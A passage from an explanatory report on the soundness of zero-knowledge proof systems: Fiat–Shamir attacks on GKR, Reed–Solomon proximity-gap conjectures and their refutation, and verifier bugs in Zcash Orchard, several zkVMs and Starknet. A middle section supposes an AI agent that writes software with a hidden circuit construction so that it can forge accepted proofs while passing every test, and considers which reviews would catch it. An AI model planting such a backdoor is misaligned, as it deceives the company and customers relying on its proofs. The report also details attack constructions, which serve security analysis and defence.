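A proof that C* outputs (0, 0) has no commercial value. The second theorem of Khovratovich and colleagues is more worrying. Given any circuit C within the protocol's depth limit, any public input and any desired output y*, they construct a new circuit that gives the same output as C on every input, yet they can make the verifier accept a proof that its output on that public input is y*.

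The new circuit computes the true output y and then passes it through one more gate arrangement,

(a − b) · (y − y*) + y*.

The circuit sets a = γ and b = γ − 1, so a − b is always 1 and the result is always y. The cheating prover pretends that a and b were both 0, which would make the result y*. To check this last stage, the GKR verifier asks for the value, at a hash-derived point, of a polynomial that encodes a, b, y and y*. The true and pretended polynomials agree if the first coordinate of that point is γ. The circuit therefore computes that coordinate in advance by simulating this stage of the proof, and uses it as γ.

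A circuit might output 1 if every payment in a batch is valid and 0 otherwise. The altered version computes the same function, so testing it on inputs would not reveal the change, but its author can produce an accepted proof that an invalid batch gave 1. Any security proof for the Fiat–Shamir version of this protocol would therefore have to depend on how an engineer wrote the circuit, not only on what it computes.

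### Who chooses the circuit

Both attacks break adaptive soundness, which covers provers that choose the circuit after seeing the hash function and commitment scheme. Non-adaptive soundness covers only circuits fixed independently of both. If non-adaptive soundness held, a verifier could be safe by insisting on a circuit from someone other than the prover.

Khovratovich and colleagues also have less practical attacks on that weaker guarantee. One uses a fixed circuit that simulates a general-purpose computer for a set number of steps, runs whatever program it receives as secret input, and outputs the result γ along with γ − 1. The prover supplies a program that can reproduce its own code, so the program can compute the commitment to itself, and from that the challenge. The circuit has to be very deep, which makes the attack inefficient. A more efficient version runs a smaller circuit that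 the prover supplies, and works if the commitment to two pieces of data is the sum of their separate commitments.

A zkVM is also a fixed machine that runs programs supplied from outside, so fixing the circuit may offer little protection if the prover can choose the program. But many proof systems block this particular attack because their provers commit to every intermediate value of the computation, while a GKR prover commits only to the secret input. If a circuit computed a commitment to all its own wires, that commitment would have to cover the steps used to compute it, and the circularity would return.

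*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, August 2026) describes another way around it. The paper concerns systems in which a program generates the statement, as when a compiler turns source code into a list of constraints. If the system hashes the program to obtain the first challenge, and the conversion is flexible enough, the program can use that challenge while generating the constraints. A cheating prover prepares a transcript that the verifier would accept, and the program then generates constraints to match it. Fenzi shows that variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. Both have the prover commit to the intermediate values, so such a commitment alone is not a general defence.

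Fenzi also proves that a small change stops these attacks, if the system derives the first challenge from the finished constraints instead of from the program that produced them. Anyone who could still cheat could also cheat the ordinary version of the protocol, in which the constraints come as a plain list. The guarantee therefore depends on the soundness of the ordinary version, which still rests on the random oracle model after the Fiat–Shamir transform.

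### Hash functions that resist provers who read the code

For some protocols, cryptographers can do without the random oracle by using a property called correlation intractability. Let R be a set of pairs (x, c), where x is a false claim together with the prover's messages so far and c is a weak challenge for it. A family of hash functions is correlation intractable for R if every efficient algorithm that receives the code of a randomly chosen h from the family has a negligible chance of finding an x for which (x, h(x)) is in R. This definition covers algorithms that read the hash function's code, which the random oracle model leaves out.

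Researchers have built such families from standard assumptions, and one result is Choudhuri, Jain and Jin's short arguments for polynomial-time computations. The constructions typically require that a procedure with complexity below a preset limit can compute the weak challenges. The hash function must be more complex than that limit. In the GKR attack, the weak challenge is the circuit's output, and the circuit contains the hash function, so no choice of h can satisfy the condition while circuits that large are allowed.

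These constructions don't cover the SNARKs in common use. Arnon and Yogev describe the constructions' practical applicability as limited, and Green knew of none that supports arbitrary programs chosen by the prover. No black-box reduction from a falsifiable assumption can show that one hash function makes the transform safe for every three-message protocol with statistical soundness, a barrier like the one Gentry and Wichs found for SNARKs. For SHA-256, correlation intractability is one more unproved assumption, as Frigo and shelat (2026) acknowledge in their specification, *Longfellow ZK*.

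The obvious defence against the GKR attack is to make the hash function harder to compute than any circuit the system accepts. Khovratovich and colleagues suggest this but leave open whether it is secure. It also has a serious drawback, because the verifier must compute the hash too, and a SNARK is meant to let the verifier do much less work than evaluating the circuit.

Arnon and Yogev avoid this overhead by adding a puzzle. After the prover's first message, a hash determines a puzzle that takes more steps to solve than the circuit has gates. The next challenge is a hash of the transcript and the solution. The circuit is too small to solve the puzzle, and the prover cannot give it the solution as an input, because the prover must commit to the inputs before learning the puzzle. The verifier only checks the solution, which is quick. In one version, solving the puzzle means building a large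 Merkle tree from the puzzle, and the verifier checks a few randomly chosen entries. A Bitcoin-style puzzle would not work, because a lucky guess can solve it immediately.

This version of Fiat–Shamir has been proved secure in a model where the circuit may also query the random oracle. The ordinary transform fails in that model. The proof covers three-message protocols that meet certain other conditions. GKR does not fit the model, so the result is evidence that this version is secure for GKR, but not a proof. The method also does not prevent the 2019 attack on Kilian's protocol.

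Longfellow uses a simpler defence. Before the first challenge, the prover hashes its first message, then the statement, and then as many zero bytes as the circuit has gates. Frigo and shelat assume that a circuit with that many gates cannot hash an input longer than itself. The zeros must come last because a hash function processes its input in order. If they came first, an attacker could hash them once and build the result into the circuit. The extra hashing is acceptable because the verifier's running time is not Longfellow's bottleneck. Cascudo and colleagues add that Longfellow was designed for a specific computation, which gives an attacker little opportunity to insert their own circuit.

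Slides for the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, propose moving Longfellow's Fiat–Shamir rules into a general specification. Orrù's *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, the August 2026 draft of that specification, states its soundness guarantee in the random oracle model and does not cite the 2025 attack. It lists as an advantage that circuits can recompute the challenges efficiently, a property that both recursive proofs and the GKR attack need.

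### When the prover also writes the program

Cryptographers disagree about how dangerous the attack is. Khovratovich and colleagues warned Polyhedra, a company whose Expander software uses a version of the GKR system, before publishing the attack, and Polyhedra issued a patch. Nobody has publicly reported the attack being used to forge a proof in a live system. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), called the attack exciting theory about "still highly contrived" situations and did not expect it to lead to practical attacks.

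The experts quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) disagree mainly about whether an attacker could get a malicious program accepted. Justin Thaler thought it unlikely, because other programs would probably be more efficient. In the near term, he worried more about coding errors. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) later described such errors in six systems, including Expander. Canetti thought the attack was probably serious. Programmers often modify code to run on different systems, complex code is hard to audit, and an attacker might slip in the malicious part unnoticed. Eylon Yogev believed that someone could use the attack to steal money.

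Whether an AI prover can use the adaptive attack depends on its job. In Gabbay's scheme for certifying an agent's actions, the agent supplies only an action and a proof. It has no influence over the circuit, so it cannot use the attack. Neither can an AI that runs a fixed, reviewed program on a customer's data.

An AI that writes the program and then proves that it ran correctly meets the attack's main condition. Suppose a company asks an agent to write software that calculates refunds from confidential sales records, and to attach a proof to each result so that customers can check it without seeing the records. The company tests the software on thousands of cases and stores the software's digest. If the agent has used the second construction of Khovratovich and colleagues, the software passes every test, but the agent can still attach a valid proof to a refund that the software would never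 calculate. An agent that only optimises someone else's circuit for speed has the same opportunity, because its employer has asked it to replace the circuit with a faster one that gives identical outputs.

The agent would not have to discover new mathematics, because the paper gives the construction. It would still need a proof system with the weakness and a reviewer who overlooks the extra code. An unexplained hash function would look odd in software that calculates refunds, but less so in a program that checks signatures or verifies other proofs, which has to compute hashes anyway.

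Reviewing the source code is not enough if the agent also controls the compiler, because the attack can be in the compiled circuit. A company could compile the reviewed source with its own tools and use a proof system with Fenzi's change or Longfellow's padding. If the customer's computer is online while the agent makes the proof, that computer can also send its own random challenges. The agent then has to commit before it learns the challenges, and there is no hash for the circuit to predict. But this brings back the network delays that the transform was meant to avoid.

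## Security parameters chosen by conjecture

Engineers who build a hash-based SNARK must choose the field size, the hash length and the number of random checks. The argument's fifth premise, that the deployed system has the size its analysis requires, depends on these choices. Many designers based them on a conjecture about error-correcting codes, because the proven bounds would have made their proofs about twice as long. In autumn 2025 several groups of cryptographers showed that the strongest form of the conjecture is false, and in 2026 AI systems helped prove much of what remained of it.

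### Bits of security

An error bound of 2^1000 · 2^-λ counts as negligible in the definition of computational soundness, but at λ = 128 it is far above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Users of a particular system need concrete security, which means that every attacker who runs for at most t steps succeeds with probability at most ε. The system has n bits of security if t/ε is at least about 2^n for every attack. An attack that takes 2^100 steps and works half the time limits a system to 101 bits, as does one that takes 2^20 steps and works with probability 2^-81. The attack on HAWK reduced the scheme's security by many bits without affecting any asymptotic claim.

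A reduction can lose bits too. Suppose a reduction turns any forger into an algorithm for a hard problem, but must guess which of the forger's 2^20 hash queries matters. It runs for about as long as the forger but succeeds about a million times less often. If every algorithm for the problem has t/ε of at least 2^128, the theorem guarantees only that the forger's t/ε is at least 2^108. Cryptographers call such a reduction loose. The designers can enlarge the problem until it has 148 bits of security, or look for a tighter proof. They can also assume that the missing 20 bits are a defect of the proof that no attack will ever exploit, which is tempting because it doesn't reduce performance.

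Many deployed hash-based SNARKs involve a similar bet, this time in their spot checks, which depend on a conjecture. Kilian's spot checks need no unproved assumption.

### Reed–Solomon codes

The tables in these systems are usually words of a Reed–Solomon code. To encode k numbers, the prover treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree below k and writes down its values at n points of a finite field. The rate is ρ = k/n, so at rate 1/4 the table is four times as long as the data. Two different polynomials of degree below k agree at no more than k − 1 points, so any two distinct valid tables, or codewords, differ in more than a fraction 1 − ρ of their positions. At low rates, changing one number in the data therefore changes almost every entry in the table.

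A dishonest prover may commit to a table that is not a codeword. The verifier therefore runs a proximity test, which should reject any table that differs from every codeword in more than a fraction δ of its positions. A few wrong entries are harmless because the remaining entries still determine the data.

FRI, a widely used test that Eli Ben-Sasson, Iddo Bentov, Yinon Horesh and Michael Riabzev published in 2018, repeatedly folds a polynomial into one with half as many coefficients. For example, with y = x², the polynomial 5 + 2x + 7x² + 3x³ has even part 5 + 7y and odd part 2 + 3y. The verifier sends a random number, say 10, and the prover commits to a table of values for the even part plus 10 times the odd part, which is 25 + 37y. Once only a constant remains, the verifier picks random positions in the first table and checks that the prover folded correctly at each.

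If the committed table differs from the nearest codeword in a fraction δ of its positions, a random query finds a discrepancy with probability δ. The false proof therefore passes t independent queries with probability (1 − δ)^t, so 128 bits of security requires 128 / log₂(1/(1 − δ)) queries, rounded up.

### How many queries 128 bits take

The security parameters now depend on how large a δ the designers may use. For δ up to (1 − ρ)/2, the unique-decoding radius, no table is within δ of more than one codeword. Up to 1 − √ρ, the Johnson radius, a table may be within δ of several codewords, but only a short list of them. No table is farther from the code than 1 − ρ, which coding theorists call capacity, because some polynomial of degree below k passes through any k entries. A cheating prover can therefore always survive a query with probability ρ, and the most optimistic assumption is that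 it can never do better.

| Rate ρ | Capacity (survival ρ) | Johnson (survival √ρ) | Unique decoding (survival (1 + ρ)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 128 queries | 256 queries | 309 queries |
| 1/4 | 64 queries | 128 queries | 189 queries |
| 1/16 | 32 queries | 64 queries | 141 queries |

These counts cover only the queries. They leave out hash collisions, the error from random folding, and the security lost through the Fiat–Shamir transform, which lets a cheating prover retry offline.

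Each query adds openings to the proof, so the choice of column affects the proof's size. *Proximity Gaps*, an explanation by the security firm zkSecurity, estimates that moving from the conjectured parameters to proven ones doubles the proof size and roughly doubles the verifier's time. The prover's time hardly changes, since most of the prover's work depends on the rate.

At rate 1/2, 128 queries give 128 bits of security if soundness holds up to capacity. For the same system, the proven security is 64 bits at the Johnson radius and 53 bits at the unique decoding radius.

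### The conjecture about random combinations

Folding creates a risk that the query count doesn't reflect. The verifier tests a random combination f + zg of two tables instead of testing f and g separately, and a combination of two bad tables can be less bad than either.

For a small example, let the codewords be the constant tables of length 4, with arithmetic modulo 101, and take f = (0, 1, 4, 9) and g = (0, 1, 2, 3). The entries of each table are all different, so neither table matches any constant in more than one position. But for z = −3 the combination is (0, −2, −2, 0), which matches a constant in two positions. The only other values of z for which this happens are −1, −2, −4 and −5. The verifier picks one of these five values with probability 5/101. In a field with 2^128 elements the probability would be 5/2^128, because the number of bad values depends on the tables and not on the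 size of the field.

In *Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2020) proved that this pattern holds in general up to the Johnson radius, so either every combination is close to the code or almost none is. They conjectured that it continues up to capacity, with the share of bad values at most roughly n^c/q, where q is the number of field elements and c is a constant. Designers of later tests adopted related conjectures. The stronger ones concern correlated agreement, which means that f and g match codewords on the same large set of positions whenever many of their combinations are close to the code.

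### What the refutations covered

In October 2025, Diamond and Gruen refuted the capacity conjecture with a counting argument in *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words*. For every constant c, they constructed an infinite sequence of Reed–Solomon codes and distances at which the share of all tables that lie near a codeword shrinks more slowly than n^c/q. A combination of two random tables is also a random table, so more combinations lie near a codeword than the conjecture allows, even though most are far from every codeword. The rates of their codes tend to 0, whereas deployed systems use fixed rates such as 1/2 or 1/4. Diamond and Gruen suggested that the conjecture might survive for rates that stay above some positive constant.

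A week later Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved three conjectures behind FRI and its successors. Two were versions of correlated agreement up to capacity. The third came from the designers of DEEP-FRI, a variant of FRI. They had conjectured that only a short list of codewords lies near any table at distances up to capacity, but published results already implied that this was false. Crites and Stewart also proved that correlated agreement with a small enough error implies short lists, so correlated agreement with an error that small is impossible wherever the lists are long.

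How much room this removes depends on the field as well as the rate, as a rough count at rate 1/2 shows. Ask for a codeword that matches a random table in a share 1/2 + γ of its positions. On any given set of that many positions, a match exists with probability q^(−γn), and for small γ there are nearly 2^n such sets. The expected number of matches is about

2^(n(1 − γ log₂ q)),

which is exponential in n if γ is below 1/log₂ q. In a field of 2^128 elements, the unsafe strip next to capacity is therefore about 1/128 wide. A cheat at the edge of the strip would survive each query with probability 0.508, so 128 bits would take 131 queries and not 128. This agrees with zkSecurity's estimate that moving to the nearest parameters not yet refuted adds 2–3% to the size of a proof. Crites and Stewart proposed new conjectures that stop at this boundary.

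Small fields give less security. Many systems compute their tables in a field of about 2^31 elements, because ordinary processors handle numbers of that size quickly, and use a larger extension field only for the random challenges. A table over the small field is also a table over the large one, so the small code's long lists also occur in the large code. The strip is then about 1/31 wide, the survival probability per query rises to 0.532, and 128 queries give about 116 bits by the same rough count. *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025) showed that classical lower bounds on list size lead to strong attacks in this setting, at parameters that deployed systems use.

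### From long lists to a false proof

Fenzi and Sanso made the danger of long lists visible with a toy protocol that captures most of the analysis of modern hash-based systems. Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*, use a protocol of this kind, which in its simplest form runs as follows:

1. The prover commits to tables f and g and claims that they encode polynomials with the values u and v at the point 0.
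2. The verifier sends a random number α.
3. The prover sends a polynomial P of degree below k.
4. The verifier checks that P(0) = u + αv, and that P matches the table f + αg at t random positions.

If the claim is false, the cheating prover needs a P that has the required value at 0 and also matches the combined table in many places. It can always match a share of about ρ by interpolation. Suppose that ℓ codewords lie within distance δ of the combined table. If their values at 0 are well spread over the q possible values, one of them has the required value with probability about ℓ/q, or close to 1 once ℓ is much larger than q. Without breaking any hash function, the prover can then send that codeword and survive each query with probability 1 − δ, which is larger than ρ.

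Counting shows that a suitable codeword exists, but not how to find it. A prover with unlimited time could search the whole list, but the list may be exponentially long, so an efficient prover needs an efficient way to pick the right entry. The refutations therefore removed a statistical guarantee near capacity without giving anyone a practical forgery. For a system designed for 128 bits of security with 128 queries at rate 1/2, list counting limits statistical soundness to at most about 116 to 125 bits, depending on the field, and the proven Johnson bound guarantees at least 64, before the other error terms. As of late 2025, there was no proof or attack between those figures.

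Estimates of the damage varied accordingly. According to the notes for an episode of the podcast Zero Knowledge featuring Fenzi and Sanso, the new results "slightly degrade conjectural security". George Kadianakis of the Ethereum Foundation, which funds work on the Ethereum blockchain, was more worried. He warned in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (2025) that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80.

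### The prize and the provable target

The answer matters particularly to Ethereum, which plans to have its computers check a short proof of each block of transactions instead of rerunning the transactions. Kadianakis pointed out that someone who can forge such a proof can create tokens from nothing or steal funds. He concluded that provable security was the only reasonable course and set deadlines for the teams that build zkVMs for Ethereum. They were to reach 100 provable bits with proofs of at most 600 KiB by the end of May 2026, and 128 provable bits with proofs of at most 300 KiB by the end of the year. The second target requires more security with half the maximum proof size, although adding security normally takes more queries, which make proofs longer. A public calculator called soundcalc estimates each team's bits from the latest proven bounds and known attacks.

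*zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) moved the final deadline forward to early December and asked for a written security argument for each complete system. A zkVM splits a long computation into segments, proves each one and then combines the proofs, and the combined system can be unsound even if every part is sound. A good score for the proximity test alone would not rule this out.

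Alongside the targets, the Foundation offered a million dollars in the Proximity Prize for proofs or refutations of the remaining conjectures. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the challenges, which concern the largest safe distance for codes at rates 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 with an error target such as 2^-128. As of early December 2026, the Foundation appeared not to have announced an award or the teams' results against the 128-bit target.

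### AI systems and the remaining gap

The prize problem suits AI systems because a computer can check a proposed proof. The ArkLib campaign's *The Million-Dollar Window* (June 2026) described a group of AI agents that wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step. The agents found exact safe distances for some small codes and refuted 28 of their own proposed approaches. They also found an unstated assumption in the 2020 paper's argument for the Johnson range and repaired that part of the argument. The question stayed open at the rates and sizes that real systems use. The following month, Jo (2026), in *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius*, gave a first result slightly beyond the Johnson bound for one of the stronger properties.

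In August the Ethereum Foundation opened better.codes, a public contest in which people use their own AI agents to try to raise the proven soundness of a single code towards 128 bits. The announcement, *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), acknowledges that deployed systems have their full 128-bit guarantee only if the conjectures are true.

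One entry bounded the list for up to 76,790 errors in a table of 262,144 positions at rate 1/2. That is only about ten errors beyond the Johnson radius of about 76,780, but Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, saw a more general idea in it. With help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they developed it into an algorithm that finds all the nearby codewords at any fixed distance below capacity, over fields of prime size.

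Their idea also explains why the Johnson bound had lasted since the 1990s. The older method uses a polynomial Q(X, Y) such that every nearby codeword P satisfies Q(X, P(X)) = 0. Such a Q must exist if it has more coefficients than conditions to meet. If P matches the table in A positions, there are roughly m²A²/(2k) coefficients and nm²/2 conditions, where m is an adjustable parameter. The coefficients outnumber the conditions only if A > √(nk), a fraction √ρ of the positions. Brakensiek and colleagues let Q depend on the derivatives of P as well. The table does not contain those derivatives, but Taylor's formula links them to the values of P. With a careful choice of Q, this link removes enough conditions to bring the required A almost down to k.

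In *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, Jeronimo (2026) soon extended the technique to the conjectures themselves, and described interactions with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro as crucial to the main results. At any fixed distance γ below capacity, the share of bad random values is at most n^C/q, where C depends on γ. This bound is compatible with the refutations, which apply in a strip that narrows as the field grows. In *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) gave a simpler account of both results and reported needing long conversations with Anthropic's Claude to understand the original papers.

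The optimistic picture was largely right in the limit, but no deployed system gains any bits of security from that yet. Jeronimo's theorem gives an error below 2^-128 only when the field has more than 2^128 · n^C elements, where n is the number of entries in the table. If C were 10, a table of 2^20 entries would require a field of 2^328 elements, while current designs use fields of 2^128 to 2^192 elements. Jeronimo doesn't give a competitive value of C or a useful guarantee for a small table of given length. The proof also requires fields of large characteristic, such as prime fields. Several newer systems use binary fields, and for some codes over those fields, researchers have ruled out a general bound of the form n^c/q beyond the Johnson radius, where q is the field size.

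Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues improved a different term, one that limits even fully proven systems. At the unique-decoding radius the classical bound on the folding error is n/q. With 2^20 entries and a field of 2^128 elements this is 2^-108, and no number of extra queries will reduce it. They replaced the combination f + αg with

f(x) + (α + βx) · g(x),

where α and β are both random. The pair can take q² values, and only a small share of them are bad. In the same example the error bound falls to about 2^-122, even at a distance close to the Johnson radius, where each query catches more. The price is one extra random number and the loss of one position of guaranteed agreement. For their toy protocol, the change allows a field of 2^136 elements in place of 2^160 and shortens the prover's message from 80 to 68 KiB.

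### Why a capable prover might look here first

The conjecture had received less scrutiny than the collision resistance of SHA-256. Cryptanalysts have attacked SHA-256 for more than two decades, and a successful attack would bring fame whatever the application. The proximity-gap conjectures date from around 2020 and mattered mainly to people who build proof systems, who had a reason to hope they were true. One of the conjectures contradicted published results, but nobody pointed this out until November 2025. A prover that had read the coding-theory literature closely could have noticed the contradiction earlier.

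Partial progress would also help an attacker more here. A slightly better collision search would still leave SHA-256 out of reach, whereas any increase in the survival probability compounds across the queries. At 128 queries, an attack that raised it from 0.508 to 0.6 would cut the security from 125 bits to 94. One that reached the Johnson value of 0.707 would leave 64 bits, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker who can retry offline. Apart from the other error terms, the proofs rule out any higher survival probability.

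A prover that forged a proof by exploiting a wrong estimate of the spot checks' error would not produce a hash collision. It would commit to its tables honestly and answer every query from them, so rewinding it would reveal no conflicting openings. The soundness theorem would still hold, but with a larger error than the designers estimated.

The evidence from 2026 does not suggest that such an attack is close. AI systems worked on the problem intensively, and their main results extended the region where soundness provably holds. The list attack lacks a way to find the nearby codewords, and the new decoding algorithm is too slow to provide one. Its running time grows as a power of q, so in a field of 2^128 elements even a running time linear in q would be infeasible. However, this evidence includes only the results that people chose to publish.

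A verifier can close this gap by accepting only parameters inside the Johnson bound. At rate 1/2, that requires 256 queries and a proof about twice as long. At rate 1/16, it requires only 64 queries, but the honest prover has to compute and hash tables eight times as long as at rate 1/2.

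## Errors in the code of deployed verifiers

The soundness theorem applies to the protocol as specified, but a prover interacts with a program that implements it. One wrong line in that program can make it accept proofs of false statements while still accepting every honest proof, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the error. A prover that finds the error can forge proofs without finding a collision or guessing a challenge, and larger security parameters don't prevent this.

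Most of the recent cases involve one of two mistakes. The first is a missing constraint in the circuit, which lets an incorrect computation satisfy all the others. The theorem still holds, but the constraints describe the wrong computation. The second is a verifier that leaves a value out of the Fiat–Shamir hash, which lets the prover choose that value after learning the challenge. The verifier is then running a different protocol from the one in the theorem.

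### A missing constraint

Suppose a circuit checks a bill for 3 items at 20 coins each. It reads the price from a signed list into a cell p and keeps a second copy, p′, in the row where it does the multiplication. That row enforces t = 3 × p′, where t is the total. The circuit also needs the copy constraint p′ = p. If engineers forget it, an honest prover still sets p′ to 20 and gets a total of 60, but a dishonest prover can set p′ to 1 and produce a valid proof that the bill is 3.

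Testing rarely catches a missing copy constraint, because tests normally run the honest prover, whose two copies of the value always agree. The mistake is also easy to miss in the source code. Halo2, the software library behind Zcash's newer circuits, has one function that writes a value into a cell and another that also adds the copy constraint. With an honest prover, both write the same value to the same cell.

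### The flaw in Zcash's Orchard pool

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide who pays whom and how much. It keeps the hidden coins in shielded pools, and the main one, Orchard, opened on 31 May 2022. Everyone who spends from Orchard is a prover, and the network's computers are the verifiers, so the system accepts proofs from strangers.

A payment in Orchard creates a note, a hidden record of an amount that belongs to an address. To spend the note, its owner publishes a number called a nullifier, which depends on the note and a secret key. The network rejects any nullifier that has appeared before. This prevents double-spending only if each note has exactly one nullifier, so the circuit must check that the spender used the key for the note's address.

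OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, explains how that check failed. Each address has two points on an elliptic curve, g and pk. The circuit derives a number from the spender's keys, multiplies g by it, and requires the result to equal pk. It multiplies in a loop of doublings and additions that has its own copy of g. One constraint kept the copy the same from round to round, but no constraint required it to equal g. A dishonest spender could therefore use a wrong key and choose the loop's point so that the result was still pk. Each wrong key gave the same note a new nullifier, which the network would accept as unused.

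Shielded Labs, an organisation that works on Zcash, hired the security researcher Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws of this kind. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby began a targeted review of the circuit with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 shortly after the model's release on 28 May, and found the flaw on 29 May. With the model's help, he wrote a complete exploit and ran it on a local test network, where it created unlimited counterfeit coins, as it would have on the real network.

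BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) reports that Hornby built the auditing framework and the model checked individual constraints. The repair was small. In the first round of the loop, the developers replaced the function that only writes the point with one that also adds a copy constraint. The existing constraint between rounds then ties every later copy to g as well.

### How the network repaired it

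Hornby reported the flaw to engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL) shortly before midnight on 29 May, and they confirmed it within hours. Their account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, explains that if they had simply published a corrected circuit, anyone could have compared the new code with the old, found the flaw and used it before the network had upgraded. Published dates for the repair range from 1 to 3 June because it had two stages and people reported them in different time zones.

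They therefore began with a temporary rule that rejected every Orchard transaction. The first attempt to activate it failed, and the second succeeded at about 03:30 UTC on 2 June. The corrected circuit required a new verifying key (the data a verifier uses to check proofs for a particular circuit), so the whole network had to switch to it at the same time. The switch took place at 04:05 UTC on 3 June, after Orchard had been closed for about a day.

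### Whether anyone used the flaw

Developers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in the four years before the repair. They cannot rule it out cryptographically, because the privacy that protects honest users would also hide counterfeiting. A proof reveals nothing about the private values behind it, and a nullifier from a wrong key looks like any other. The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) reports a comparison with Bitcoin, where a bug in 2010 let someone create 184 billion coins. Bitcoin's transactions are public, so people saw the coins immediately and rolled the ledger back.

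Zcash has one public check, called the turnstile. The network keeps a running total of the coins in each pool and blocks any withdrawal that exceeds it. A counterfeiter could have created any number of coins inside Orchard but could have taken out only as many as other people had put in. This is why Wilcox and colleagues describe the possible counterfeiting as unlimited, while OSV's entry describes the total supply as protected. BlockSec points out that small withdrawals would not have triggered the turnstile. The shortfall would have appeared only when the remaining owners tried to withdraw more than was left.

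Wilcox and colleagues think past exploitation is unlikely. They argue that the flaw had escaped expert cryptographers for years, that Hornby is unusually skilled and had the latest tools, and that the network repaired the flaw within days. TheRepair's speed matters only for the days after the discovery, and the other points concern how many people could have found the flaw earlier. Schneier wrote in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026) that there is no way of knowing whether anyone used the flaw to steal money.

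Later evidence may narrow the uncertainty. On 28 July Zcash opened a replacement pool, Ironwood, and restricted Orchard to withdrawals. Galaxy Research, part of an investment company, argues that emptying Orchard without the turnstile showing an excess would prove nobody used the flaw. Two days after the change, about 3.29 million coins remained in Orchard.

Even an empty pool would not rule out counterfeiting. If some owners have lost their keys, counterfeit coins could leave the pool unnoticed, up to the amount those owners can no longer claim. The flaw also made theft possible, which the turnstile cannot detect. Someone who knew the contents of another person's note could have forged permission to spend it. An attacker could have learned those contents by, for example, breaking into the software wallet of a user who kept the spending key on a separate device. The owner would eventually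 find the money gone, but might not be able to tell this attack from an ordinary theft of the key.

### A value left out of the hash

The other common mistake is in how the verifier computes its challenges. Suppose a program's correct outputs are 6 and 8, with arithmetic modulo 101, and the prover has committed to the run of the program. The prover publishes two outputs, u and v. The verifier takes a challenge r and checks that

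u + r · v = 6 + 8r,

where the value of the right-hand side comes from the commitment. If u and v are wrong, the equation holds for at most one of the 101 possible values of r. Hashing u and v along with the commitment to obtain r therefore leaves the prover dependent on luck.

If the program hashes the commitment but not u and v, the prover can compute r before choosing its outputs. If r is 10, the right-hand side is 86. The prover can claim that u is 7 and solve 7 + 10v = 86 to get v = 18. The verifier will then accept both false outputs. A larger field would not prevent this, because the prover does not need luck to solve the equation.

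In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a group of such errors, under the name Frozen Heart, in several independent implementations of three proof systems. The original research paper for one of these systems, Bulletproofs, had recommended an incomplete hash. In 2024 Oana Ciobotaru, Maxim Peter and Vesselin Velichkov described the Last Challenge Attack on a verifier for PLONK, a widely used SNARK. The verifier computed its final challenge without the last elements of the proof, so a prover could choose those elements afterwards.

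OtterSec published the same type of error in six zkVMs and related proof systems in March 2026:

| System | Values missing from the hash | Date fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed results of sumcheck runs | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Totals used to compare the machine's parts | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | The program's public data, including its output | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | 29 December 2025 |
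| Expander | Public inputs | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Results for memory reads, writes and table lookups | 5 March 2026 |

In several of these systems, a forger only had to solve a few linear equations, as in the example with 7 and 18. In Ceno the equations led to a quadratic, and in Cairo-M they were harder but still solvable. OtterSec invited readers to use the flaws in Jolt and Nexus to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The attack on GKR by Khovratovich and colleagues is different because it works even when the verifier hashes everything it should.

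OtterSec attributes the repetition partly to how researchers write papers. A paper usually describes an interactive protocol, in which the order of messages stops the prover from changing a value after seeing the challenge. The programmer has to work out what the hash must include. In a system with many layers, the people who write each layer may assume that another layer has hashed a value. Every extra hash also takes time, so programmers are under pressure to leave out values that seem harmless. The fixes took only a line or two of code, and four of the six teams made them within a week of the report.

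### A forged proof for Starknet's verifier

Three months after that publication, the same kind of error appeared in stwo-cairo, Starknet's proof system. Starknet processes transactions away from Ethereum and sends Ethereum a proof that it followed the rules. It held about $400 million of users' assets in early July 2026. Yi Sun's company Axiom, which works on another zkVM called OpenVM, had built an AI system that searches for soundness bugs. Sun (2026) describes the company's use of it on stwo-cairo in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor*.

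The flaw was in a check that the parts of the virtual machine agree with one another. For example, if the processor uses a value from memory, the memory must have supplied that value. Each part adds up fractions that represent the items it has used or supplied, and the totals must sum to zero. The prover supplied one of the totals, and the verifier left it out of the hash. If an incorrect run made the other totals come to 37, the prover could set this one to −37 to bring the sum to zero.

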